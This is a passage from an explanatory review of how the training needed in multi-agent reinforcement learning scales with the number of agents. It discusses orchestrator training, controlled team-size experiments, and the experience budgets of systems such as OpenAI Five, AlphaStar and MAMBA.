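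- Training all the agents together is unstable. Frozen sub-agents do not change while the orchestrator learns, so they are not a moving target.

With a single learner, training becomes a form of single-agent reinforcement learning. The orchestrator still has many ways to divide a task, and early in training it tends to do everything itself. The Kimi Team therefore added a reward for creating sub-agents. That reward alone would encourage the orchestrator to create many useless sub-agents, so the team added another based on how many assigned subtasks the sub-agents complete. Both extra rewards shrink to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the quality of the result.

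To save computation, the orchestrator was first trained with small sub-agents and later with larger ones. Training also limited "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step and its three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30, the group counts as 31 critical steps instead of 53. This limit favors short waiting times but does not cap total work.

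| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 alone | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test of parallel work | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the team also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Part of the gain on BrowseComp comes from giving each sub-agent its own working memory. A single agent that cleared its memory when the memory was full scored 74.9, much closer to the team's 78.4.

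Kimi announced the system with up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and Zhang reports 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6. These figures describe how large a team the orchestrator can direct, not how many agents learned together. The main text of the technical report does not state how much computation it took to train the orchestrator. The model had already been pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, on top of the 15 trillion text tokens used for its predecessor.

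Several smaller projects also keep the worker models fixed. *E³-Orch* (2026) updates only the orchestrator, treats the other agents as part of the environment, and rewards good results, low cost and workable plans. *PFedMA* (2026) trained its orchestrator on four Nvidia A800 processors, using at most 220 updates with batches of 64, or 14,080 samples in total. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used a single H100 processor for each training run. These figures exclude the pretraining of the language models.

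Freezing the other agents limits what the team can learn, because a sub-agent that misunderstands its instructions will keep misunderstanding them. *UnifiedPlayers* (Liao, Zhao and Cao, 2026) instead trains all three members of a team: one sets problems, one solves them and one writes programs that check the solutions. Each member's learning changes the data or rewards of the others. For example, if the checker starts accepting everything, the solver can collect rewards for wrong answers. *UnifiedPlayers* therefore trains one member at a time and holds the other two fixed, much as Nash-CA does.

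With one of the two base models tested, the fully trained team averaged 56.4% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.7% for the best earlier method. The three members have different roles and learn one at a time, so this result does not show how well the approach would work for a large team whose agents all act and learn at once.

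## Experiments that change only the number of agents

Adding agents may multiply the amount of training a team needs, raise it in proportion to the team's size, or leave it unchanged, depending on the task. The direct way to measure the effect is to train one algorithm on one task with teams of several sizes and count the training steps. Few published experiments do this. Most compare algorithms, and they often change the map, the number of goals or the opponents along with the team size.

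### What a fair test needs

A fair test keeps the kind of task, the algorithm, the tuning effort and the target score the same for every team size, and measures how many steps each team takes to reach the target.

Keeping the task the same while adding agents is partly a matter of judgement. Ten robots on a floor built for two get in each other's way, but a floor five times as large means longer trips, so ideally a study would test both sizes. A fixed target of ten deliveries per episode is easier for eight robots than for two, so a share of the best known result for each team size is usually a better target.

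Equal tuning effort can lead to different settings for each team size, because a learning rate that suits two agents may suit ten badly. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) kept the effort equal by giving every algorithm 40 tuning trials on each task. Tuning can matter more than team size. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Warehouse Automation* (2025), a student project by Allman, Thang and colleagues, QMIX learned nothing in two million steps with its default settings. It learned to deliver packages after several changes, including extending the period of decreasing exploration from 50,000 steps to five million.

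### Why most papers report final scores

Most papers give every algorithm the same number of steps and report the score at the end. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) used 10 million steps for foraging and 40 million for warehouse tasks to compare the algorithms fairly. But *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (2025) followed an earlier benchmark in using 2 million steps for algorithms that reuse old experience and 20 million for those that don't.

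Comparing final scores after a fixed number of training steps is a sensible way to rank algorithms. The researchers know in advance how much training the experiment will take, and every algorithm gets a score, even a weak one that might never reach a set target. But final scores reveal little about how the training needed grows with the number of agents. If a team of two reached its best score after one million steps and a team of four after nine million, a test at ten million steps would not show that difference.

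The area under the learning curve preserves some of the missing information, because a team that learns late has a low average score over the whole run. But it can't replace a count of steps, since a low area can also come from a low final score.

### MADDPG with two to six agents

In an early comparison across team sizes, Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG in 2017 against DDPG, a single-agent algorithm that each agent ran independently. In their physical deception task, N agents share a space with N landmarks, and at least one agent has to reach the landmark chosen as the target. An adversary also tries to reach the target but isn't told which landmark it is, so the agents do best to spread out and cover all of them.

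| Agents trained with | Adversary trained with | Agents' success, N = 2 | Agents' success, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 81.5% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 69.6% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 35.7% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 18.4% |

Success fell in every pairing, and it fell much more for the independent learners. But the four-agent version also had four landmarks instead of two, so the experiment changed the task as well as the number of agents. The adversary was learning too, so each team's score also depended on how the adversary was trained. With four agents, for example, DDPG teams did better against an adversary trained with MADDPG than against one trained with DDPG.

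In a second task, cooperative navigation, agents had to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. The number of landmarks again rose with the number of agents.

| Algorithm | Distance from landmarks, N = 3 | Distance, N = 6 | Collisions per episode, N = 3 | Collisions, N = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 1.767 | 3.345 | 0.209 | 1.366 |
| DDPG | 1.858 | 3.350 | 0.375 | 1.585 |

Increasing the number of agents from three to six raises the number of pairs that can collide from three to 15, a factor of five. Collisions rose by a factor of 6.5 with MADDPG and 4.2 with DDPG, so much of the increase may reflect the larger number of pairs. MADDPG's small advantage in distance almost disappeared with six agents.

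Lowe and colleagues trained these models until they stopped improving and did not report how long that took for each team size. The results therefore show that larger teams ended up with worse policies on these tasks, but they do not show how much more training those teams needed.

### More agents on the same map

*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) varies the number of agents while keeping the map, number of tasks and training budget fixed. In its test environment, agents choose tasks scattered over a grid, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task, the closest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. The team earns more for finishing sooner.

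One experiment compared teams of three and five agents, with 12 tasks on a small map, and the other compared teams of five and nine, with 25 tasks on a map 25 times as large. The table shows average returns over five runs for five of the methods. MAA2C is a simpler method related to MAPPO.

| Method | Small map, 3 agents | Small map, 5 agents | Large map, 5 agents | Large map, 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
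| Independent Q-learning | 496 | 488 | 854 | 872 |
| VDN | 499 | 501 | 867 | 909 |
| QMIX | 502 | 500 | 856 | 900 |
| MAPPO | 513 | 507 | 846 | 908 |
| MAA2C | 513 | 507 | 872 | 929 |

On the small map, going from three to five agents lowered the return for six of the eight methods tested at both sizes, but never by more than 2%. On the large map, all eight methods did better with nine agents than with five, by 2% to 7%, though some of these gains are within the margin of error. MAPPO and its independent counterpart IPPO have identical scores in all four settings, so they may not count as separate evidence.

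When all agents are free to choose among 25 tasks, five agents have 9,765,625 joint choices and nine have about 3.8 trillion, almost 400,000 times as many. Yet the team of nine earned more reward after the same 20 million steps. However, Cardei and colleagues could run a central Q-learner only with three agents, because it needs one output per joint action.

The five-to-nine comparison comes close to the fair test described above, because both team sizes used the same settings. The three-to-five comparison is further from it, because some methods used different settings for the two sizes. In both comparisons, the best possible return also changes with team size, because more agents can finish the same tasks sooner. Nine agents may therefore have had a higher return than five but fallen further short of their best possible return. Agents also chose the same task more often as teams grew.

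Adding agents helps much more with warehouse robots. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained teams of two and four robots on the same small map ("tiny"), and a team of four on a larger one. Robots earn a reward only when they deliver a shelf. In the table, QPLEX is a more flexible relative of QMIX, and HAPPO is a policy-gradient method that updates the agents one after another.

| Method | Tiny map, 2 robots | Tiny map, 4 robots | Larger map, 4 robots |
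|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| QPLEX | 0.61 | 11.73 | 0.94 |
| MAA2C | 2.25 | 6.87 | 1.38 |
| MAPPO | 2.91 | 17.10 | 4.14 |
| HAPPO | 1.46 | 24.07 | 9.69 |

Of the 11 methods tested, seven scored higher with four robots than with two on the tiny map, one scored lower, and three earned almost nothing with either. Four robots can deliver more shelves than two, but six methods more than doubled their scores. A likely reason is that four robots are more likely than two to find by chance the rare reward that starts the learning. Most of the methods also shared one network among all robots, so one robot's success could improve the behavior of the others. HAPPO also scored higher with four robots, even though each had its own network, so sharing cannot be the whole explanation. Scores varied a lot between runs. For example, MAA2C scored 6.87 ± 7.12 with four robots.

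Moving four robots to the larger map reduced MAPPO's score from 17.10 to 4.14. If researchers had enlarged the map while adding robots, they could easily have concluded that larger teams learn more slowly.

A policy trained with few robots may fail when more are added. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) trained warehouse robots with IPPO in a team of four and tested them in larger teams, where performance dropped quickly because the robots collided more often. This test measures how well a policy transfers to a larger team, not how much training that team would need from scratch.

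### Foraging, navigation and StarCraft

*SPECTra* (Park, Seong and Ko, 2025) describes varying the number of agents as a standard way to set a task's difficulty, with more agents making coordination harder. But in level-based foraging on a 10 by 10 grid, *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that teams with fewer agents took more steps to reach a high return. The experiment also varied the amount of food, so it doesn't isolate the effect of team size.

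The standard foraging tasks have the same problem. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) defined seven that differ in grid size, number of agents, how much each agent sees, and whether every item needs the whole team. The newer tasks of Papadopoulos and colleagues also change several things at once. MAA2C's average returns on four of them were:

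| Agents | Items | Grid | Viewing distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11 × 11 | 4 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 × 20 | 7 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 4 | 30 × 30 | 7 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 5 | 25 × 25 | 8 | 0.52 |

The smallest team did worst, but this could be because its agents saw less or because of some other difference between the tasks.

Larger teams also scored worse in two other tasks from the same benchmark, by amounts that depended heavily on the algorithm. In Spread, a version of cooperative navigation, all 11 methods scored lower with five agents than with four, and lower again with eight. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which penalises distance from landmarks, because larger teams have more landmarks to cover. QPLEX had the best score with four agents (−767) but the worst with eight (−13,260). MAPPO scored −971 with four agents and −5,926 with eight, the best result for that team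 size. In Pressure Plate, where agents open rooms for each other by standing on plates, MAPPO's score fell from −136 with four agents to −494 with six, while QMIX's fell from −211 to −3,462.

StarCraft battles are even harder to compare by team size. *MAGIC* (2026) reports final win rates and areas under the learning curve for several methods, and the table shows those for MAPPO. The team sizes for the two largest battles come from *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

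| Battle | Agents | Final win rate | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 5 | 90.5% | 68.5 |
| 5 Protoss units against 5 | 5 | 47.5% | 22.3 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 6 | 71.2% | 44.1 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots | 8 | 94.1% | 80.2 |
| Mixed team (MMM2) | 10 | 81.4% | 51.5 |

One team of five had the second-highest win rate and another had the lowest, while the team of eight learned best by both measures. Unit types and enemy strength matter more here than the number of agents.

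### Gradient noise and convergence with up to 1,500 agents

*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* tests the widest range of team sizes. It first measures how the noise in each agent's policy gradient grows with the number of agents. Theory predicts roughly linear growth when the rest of the task stays comparable. In the test game, each of N agents places one unit of demand on one of N resources, and all agents share a penalty for overloading resources. The game is simple enough to calculate the true gradient exactly, so the researchers compared it with estimates from 4,000 sampled joint actions.

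The variance rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. It grew 640-fold while the number of agents grew 300-fold, slightly faster than linear growth. Over the same range, the number of joint actions rose from 3,125 to a number with 4,765 digits.

The paper's method, DG-PG, adds a second learning signal that does not get noisier as the team grows. It requires an analytical model of the system, which is a set of equations describing an efficient state. In one task, agents assign computing jobs to servers, and the model sets each server's target load in proportion to its capacity. If two servers have capacities of 10 and 30 and the total load is 20, their target loads are 5 and 15. An agent that puts a job on a server already above its target gets a signal to do so less often. This signal depends on the servers the agent affects, not on the whole team's reward. In the congestion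 game, the signal's variance levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards.

DG-PG then combines the two signals:

new gradient = (1 − α) × ordinary policy gradient + α × direction towards the recommended state

where α is between 0 and 1. The agents need the model only during training. The recommended state doesn't have to be reachable, but moving towards it must improve the team's return.

The researchers compared DG-PG with MAPPO and IPPO on the server task, using equally simple linear models for all three. MAPPO and IPPO trained for 500 episodes and DG-PG for 200. With two agents, all three performed about equally well. The scores for larger teams are penalties, so values closer to zero are better.

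| Agents | DG-PG | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10.97 | −21.63 | −23.04 |
| 10 | −9.69 | −29.40 | −28.71 |

This fits the explanation that noise from teammates holds back the ordinary methods, but team size is probably not the only cause. MAPPO and IPPO using ordinary neural networks failed to learn good policies in about 20 runs with five or even two agents. The researchers attribute this partly to the task, which has unequal servers, irregular arrivals and two very different kinds of job.

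DG-PG worked with neural networks. The researchers trained it with up to 1,500 agents on the server task and on a power-grid task, in which generators have to meet demand cheaply. They counted a run as converged when its reward first came within 10% of its average over episodes 31 to 50.

| Agents | Servers: episodes | Servers: minutes | Power grid: episodes | Power grid: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
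| 10 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 12.7 |
| 200 | 4.3 | 18.2 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| 500 | 5.7 | 19.8 | 7.7 | 17.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 | 23.8 | 9.0 | 22.8 |
| 1,500 | 6.3 | 35.5 | 7.7 | 22.9 |

The number of episodes needed for convergence hardly changed, but an "episode" here is a round of training whose size varied. On the server task, a round contained 12 simulated runs of 3,000 steps with ten agents and only one such run with 1,500 agents. Convergence therefore took about 194,000 environment steps with ten agents and 19,000 with 1,500. The number of agent steps used for updates rose from about 650,000 to 2.8 million, roughly fourfold for 150 times as many agents.

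Several other things changed with team size. The largest networks had hidden layers eight times as wide as the smallest. With 50 or more agents, each agent on the server task chose a group of servers, and a fixed rule picked the server within the group. Each agent in a team of 1,500 therefore had 75 options instead of 1,500. The fixed rule seems to have made the task easier, because the score for choosing at random improved from −53 with 20 agents to −38 with 50. Convergence was defined by how quickly a team reached its own final level, so it doesn't show whether that level was good. In a separate comparison of performance, with 200 or more servers, DG-PG slightly outperformed a standard scheduling rule that sees every server.

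The paper also proves that the number of updates DG-PG needs does not depend on the number of agents. The proof assumes that the gradient is large whenever the team is far from its best return, and that the constant in this condition stays the same as the team grows. In the combination lock with two settings per dial, that constant would have to be at least 160 for ten agents and 117,000 for twenty. The lock also has no analytical model that could point agents towards the right combination without revealing it.

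### Telling exponential from polynomial growth

Once an experiment has recorded the number of steps T that teams of different sizes n need to reach the same target, a graph can help to identify the type of growth:

- For exponential growth, T = a × bⁿ, so log T = log a + n log b. Plotting log T against n gives a straight line.
- For polynomial growth, T = a × nᵏ, so log T = log a + k log n. Plotting log T against log n gives a straight line with slope k.

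With only a few small teams, the results can look straight on both a log-log plot and a semi-log plot, which makes polynomial growth hard to distinguish from exponential growth. Suppose training n agents takes n² million steps, so teams of two, three and four agents need 4, 9 and 16 million. An exponential curve through the first and last points gives 8 million for three agents, and ordinary variation between runs could easily hide the difference. Doubling the team size each time is much more informative. Teams of 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents would need 4, 16, 64 and 256 million steps, while an exponential curve through the first and last points gives about 7 million for four agents and 24 million for eight.

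The student project by Allman and colleagues shows how much can depend on the choice of curve. They list 20, 30 and 40 million training steps for two, four and six warehouse robots trained with QMIX, and describe the growth as faster than linear. In fact, the three numbers lie on a straight line. Two other curves through the first and last points also come close to the middle one:

| Curve | 2 robots | 4 robots | 6 robots | 10 robots | 50 robots |
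|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 260 |
| Polynomial (k = 0.63) | 20 | 31 | 40 | 55 | 152 |
| Exponential | 20 | 28 | 40 | 80 | 82,000 |

The curves differ by less than three million steps for four robots, but by a factor of more than 500 for 50 robots, which Allman and colleagues consider a typical team size in industry. The data also do not meet the conditions for a fair test. The map grew with the team, and the larger teams did not reach the same target, since the return fell from 3.25 with two robots to 1.45 with six.

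Leaving out large teams that never reach the target within the training budget can also distort the curve by making growth look slower than it is. It is better to record these runs as needing more than the budget. An algorithm can stop working beyond a certain number of agents, as some versions did when the switch riddle went from three agents to four, and a smooth curve can't describe that failure.

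Testing a wide range of agent counts can rule out exponential growth even when an experiment has other flaws. On the server task, DG-PG needed 5.4 training rounds with 10 agents and 6.3 with 1,500. If the number of rounds had grown by just 1% with each added agent, it would have multiplied by about 2.7 million over that range.

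## How much experience large systems have used

The best-known multi-agent systems have trained on between 100 million and ten trillion environment steps. Little of that variation is due to the number of agents.

### Frames, steps and years of play

Single-agent learning on Atari video games provides a baseline. In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned 49 of these games, starting from scratch each time. It trained for 50 million decisions per game. Because it chose an action every fourth frame, this amounted to 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. The original paper gives the figure as 50 million frames, but that many would last less than ten days.

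A later test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 decisions per game, or just under two hours of play. In 2021 EfficientZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, scored above the human reference level on the median game within this limit, and later methods have scored higher. EfficientZero roughly matched DQN's results with a five-hundredth of the experience, so even with one agent the amount needed depends heavily on the algorithm.

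Reports on large systems count experience in frames, steps, episodes or years of simulated play. To convert between them, one needs to know how often the agents act. OpenAI (2019) put the training of OpenAI Five, a team of agents that plays the video game Dota 2, at about 45,000 years of self-play. A year has about 31.6 million seconds and the agents acted 7.5 times per second, so this comes to

45,000 × 31.6 million × 7.5 ≈ 1.07 × 10¹³ environment steps.

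The agents acted on every fourth frame, so the same training amounts to 4.3 × 10¹³ frames, or roughly 530 million games of 20,000 steps each. Counting the five agents on one side separately gives 5.3 × 10¹³ agent steps. Press reports have used both ways of counting. According to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), an earlier stage of the project produced 180 years of play per day, or 900 years counting each of the five bots separately.

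### Five agents per side in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five learned the game. Copies of one network controlled all five heroes, with an extra input identifying each copy's hero. Teammates share their vision, so the copies received almost the same information, which removed much of the difficulty of a Dec-POMDP. The team played against its latest version in 80% of training games and against older versions in the rest.

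Each hero had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from at an average step. Even the lower figure gives a team of five 3.3 × 10¹⁹ joint actions, about three million times the number of environment steps in all of training. The team therefore became strong after trying at most a tiny fraction of its joint actions. The reward function also helped by including signals such as heroes dying and resources collected, which Berner and colleagues considered important, as did hand-written rules for buying the heroes' items.

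OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation on network updates alone by the time it beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so this is about 6.7 × 10²² operations. The updates accounted for roughly 30% of the total cost, choosing the agents' actions for another 30%, running the games for 30%, and other overheads for 10%. Training ran for 180 days, spread over ten months. The system then won 99.4% of 7,257 matches over four days of public games, but those wins include 3,140 games that opponents abandoned.

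Much of that computation went into coping with changes to the project. The researchers changed the network, the observations and the supported game rules more than twenty times, carrying over the trained network each time instead of starting again. They then trained a second team from scratch with the final settings. This run took two months and used 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, about a fifth of the original amount. The second team won over 98% of games against the original. Both runs had the same number of agents and ended in the same version of the game.

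The project also provides some evidence on how the number of possible line-ups affects training. Two teams of five can be formed in 4,900,896 ways from 17 heroes, and in about 11 million ways from 18. Training slowed very little when OpenAI went from five heroes to 18. OpenAI then tried up to 25 heroes, which allow about 824 million line-ups. Those teams kept improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the championship match. OpenAI had not established why, but suggested that the network might be too small or that new heroes needed more training to catch up.

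### One agent for hundreds of units

AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, uses a single agent to command a whole army and its economy, so a match has only two agents. The StarCraft battles in earlier sections instead treat each soldier as an agent. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, estimate that AlphaStar's agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. It picks an action in parts, such as what to do, which units should do it and where, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. As in the power plant with 1,000 control variables, the combinations exist whether one agent makes all the decisions or several share them.

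Twelve agents learned at the same time, although only two play in a match. In StarCraft, one strategy can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, so agents that play only against themselves may keep returning to the same strategies. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained three main agents, one for each of the game's races, alongside nine "exploiters" that looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole group. In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

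Each of AlphaStar's twelve learners used 32 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) for 44 days, or 384 TPUs in total. A learner processed about 50,000 agent steps per second and used each step twice, so it received about 25,000 new steps per second. Over 44 days, that comes to about 9.5 × 10¹⁰ new steps per learner, or 1.1 × 10¹² for all twelve. AlphaStar averaged 0.37 seconds between observations, so each learner's steps amount to about 1,100 years of play. This agrees fairly well with figures for an earlier version. Bit-tech reported that each of its agents got up to 200 years of play in 14 days on 16 TPUs, which scales to up to about 1,260 years in 44 days on 32 TPUs.

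The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but they had first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which already put them above 84% of players. In the smaller experiments, each limited to 10¹⁰ steps, an agent that made full use of human data reached a rating of 1,540, while one that used none reached 149, well below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" bot. Learning StarCraft from nothing would therefore have taken more steps than AlphaStar used.

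### Capture the Flag and hide-and-seek

In Capture the Flag, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play it in teams of two on randomly generated maps. The agents saw only the pixels on their screens and the game's points. Each player took 4,500 actions in a five-minute game, so 450,000 games gave a learner about 2.0 × 10⁹ agent steps, or 4.3 years of play.

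Thirty agents with separate networks trained together in 1,920 parallel game processes, acting as each other's teammates and opponents. Weaker agents periodically copied stronger ones. Training took about 6.1 × 10¹⁰ agent steps in total, or 1.5 × 10¹⁰ environment steps, since each game had four players. Ordinary self-play with a reward only for winning produced no learning. The successful agents also learned how much to value each kind of point, such as those for picking up a flag, so they received rewards throughout the game.

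These agents won more often than strong human players. Two professional game testers won only 25% of their games against a pair of the agents, even after twelve hours of practice. But on a single fixed map, the testers learned the agents' preferred routes and came to win consistently.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes training one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders first learned to run away and then to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in over ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand. Reaching this stage took 34 hours and 132.3 million episodes of 240 steps, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ environment steps. After 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter.

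The agents were not rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps. Each team's progress gave the other a new problem of about the right difficulty, so in this game the other learners helped exploration as well as making the environment less stable. Agents with separate networks went through the same stages but needed more experience than agents that shared one. Baker and colleagues also found that halving the batch size from 64,000 chunks of experience to 32,000 barely changed the number of episodes needed, but runs with 16,000 or fewer never succeeded.

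### Hanabi with two to five players

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. When researchers at DeepMind and Google introduced it as a benchmark in 2019, they set a limit of 100 million environment steps for comparing algorithms. They trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, up to this limit for each number of players, which took about a week on one graphics processor. Rainbow scored about 21 out of a possible 25 points with two players, 19 with three, 18 with four and 15 with five.

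Despite the drop, a good five-player team need not score less than a smaller one. One hand-written program averaged almost 25 points with five players but fewer than 20 with two. Like the solution to the hats riddle, it relies on a code that uses one hint to give every other player information about their own cards. Larger teams therefore had a better strategy available, but Rainbow did not find it.

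Hanabi still does not isolate the effect of team size. Each player holds five cards in games of two or three players and four cards in larger games. Players also take turns, so an environment step is one player's move, and the limit allowed each player 50 million moves in two-player games but only 20 million in five-player games.

### The budgets side by side

The table counts experience in environment steps where all agents share one budget and in agent steps where each learner has its own.

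| System | Agents in a game | Experience | Computation | Length of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 10, in two teams | 1.1 × 10¹³ environment steps | 770 petaflop/s-days for updates alone | 180 days | Beat the world champions |
| AlphaStar | 2 | 9.5 × 10¹⁰ agent steps for each of 12 learners | 384 TPUs | 44 days | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| Capture the Flag | 4, in two teams | 2.0 × 10⁹ agent steps for each of 30 learners | 1,920 game processes | 450,000 games per learner | Won more often than strong human players |
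| Hide-and-seek | 2 to 6, in two teams | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ environment steps | Batches of 64,000 ten-step chunks | 34 hours | Hiders learned to lock the ramps away |
| Hanabi (Rainbow) | 2 to 5, in one team | 10⁸ environment steps for each team size | One graphics processor | About 7 days | 21 points with two players, 15 with five |

OpenAI Five had the most agents and by far the most experience, but the table cannot show that one caused the other because the systems also differed in other ways. A Dota 2 game lasts about 20,000 steps, while a round of hide-and-seek lasts 240. AlphaStar learned from human games first, and the Capture the Flag agents had to learn to see from pixels. The goals also ranged from beating world champions to comparing algorithms under a fixed limit, and an easier goal, such as beating beginners instead of professionals, can take far less training.

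OpenAI's second run is another reason for caution, because the resources it used differed from the first run's by a factor of five even though the number of agents was the same. None of these projects was designed as a controlled test of team size. The table does show that teams have learned games with extremely large numbers of joint actions, and that the most ambitious projects needed thousands of years of play to do it.

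### Six poker players at a lower cost than two

In poker, a system for six players needed far less computation than an earlier one for two. Libratus, which beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, took about 15 million processor core-hours to develop its strategy. Pluribus, by the same researchers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals at the six-player game two years later. It took 12,400 core-hours, or eight days on a 64-core server, which is about 1/1,200 of what Libratus used.

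Both programs used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation rather than standard deep reinforcement learning. In this method, a program plays against copies of itself and shifts towards actions that would have done better. Neither program used a neural network. Pluribus needed less computation mainly because of better algorithms, above all a way to search only a few moves ahead during play instead of to the end of the hand.

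The two programs also had different goals. In two-player poker, a Nash equilibrium strategy does not lose on average against any opponent, but with six players it offers no such guarantee. Brown and Sandholm aimed to build a program that would beat strong players in practice, so they did not need this guarantee.

### Many drivers in one world

In self-play driving, extra agents can reduce the computation needed for each unit of experience. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy in GIGAFLOW, a simulator where up to 150 road users share each world. All the road users used the same network, and each learned from its own rewards. The policy learned from 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without any human driving data, and achieved the best results at the time on three driving benchmarks.

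A single machine with eight graphics processors simulated and trained on 42 years of driving per hour, and the run took less than ten days. OpenAI Five averaged 250 years of Dota 2 per day, or about 52 years per hour counting each of its five heroes separately, but it needed at least 80,000 processor cores to run the games. Driving is much easier to simulate than Dota 2, so the comparison is better evidence about simulators than about learning.

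The driving policy learned from about 10¹² agent steps. Each world had at most 150 agents, so this is at least 6.7 billion environment steps.

The extra experience is useful because each driver mostly has to deal with the few cars around it. If all 150 drivers had to act together to earn a single reward, the extra experience would be much less useful.

### Practising in a learned model

Model-based methods are meant to reduce the number of steps needed in the real task. They learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and train the policy partly on simulated experience. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that this can save many interactions with the environment, but the model's errors may build up with each predicted step.

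Egorov and Shpilman (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method of this kind for teams, called MAMBA. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The team plays an episode in the real environment and stores what happened.
2. The world model learns from stored episodes to predict each agent's next situation and reward.
3. Starting from stored situations, the model imagines the next 15 steps, with all agents following their current policies.
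4. The agents improve their policies on this imagined experience.

Because imagined teammates follow their current policies, the agents also avoid learning from outdated behaviour, as they would with ordinary experience replay.

MAMBA lets each agent send the others a 160-bit description of its predicted situation. Egorov and Shpilman borrowed a small data limit from Atari research, giving every method between 100,000 and 500,000 steps on the StarCraft benchmark. The table shows the percentage of battles won.

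| Battle | Team size | Steps | MAMBA | Best method without a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers against 3 zealots | 3 | 100,000 | 90 | 0 |
| 8 marines against 8 | 8 | 100,000 | 80 | 45 |
| Zerglings and banelings on both sides | 24 | 100,000 | 39 | 93 |
| 25 marines against 25 | 25 | 200,000 | 27 | 8 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 27 | 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

MAMBA did best in 22 of the 23 battles. In the other, MAPPO won 93% of the time. The scores do not show whether team size limits MAMBA, because the battles also differ in difficulty.

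MAMBA lost its advantage as agents were added in a second task, in which trains have to reach their destinations on a shared rail network. With five trains, 300,000 steps were enough for MAMBA to learn well, but not for a competition-winning method that uses no model. With ten trains and a million steps, MAMBA was still ahead, but by less. With 15 trains, it needed more steps than the other method. Egorov and Shpilman suspect that the busier network was harder to model and required both a more powerful model and more data. The map with 15 trains was also larger and had more cities, so the number of trains may not be the only cause.

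*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) extends MAMBA to tasks where the team must also keep some cost, such as lost soldiers, below a limit. It compares the new method with a version of MAPPO that handles the same limits without a world model. In the median StarCraft configuration, the MAPPO version needed 10 to 20 times as many steps to match the cost and win rate that the new method reached after 100,000 steps. In five of 23 configurations, it did not match them even with 50 times as many.

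The world model gave the team a good policy early, but with 50 times the steps, the method without a model had both a lower cost and a higher win rate in 18 of 24 configurations. The world model also predicted lower costs than the team incurred in 17 of 18 runs checked.

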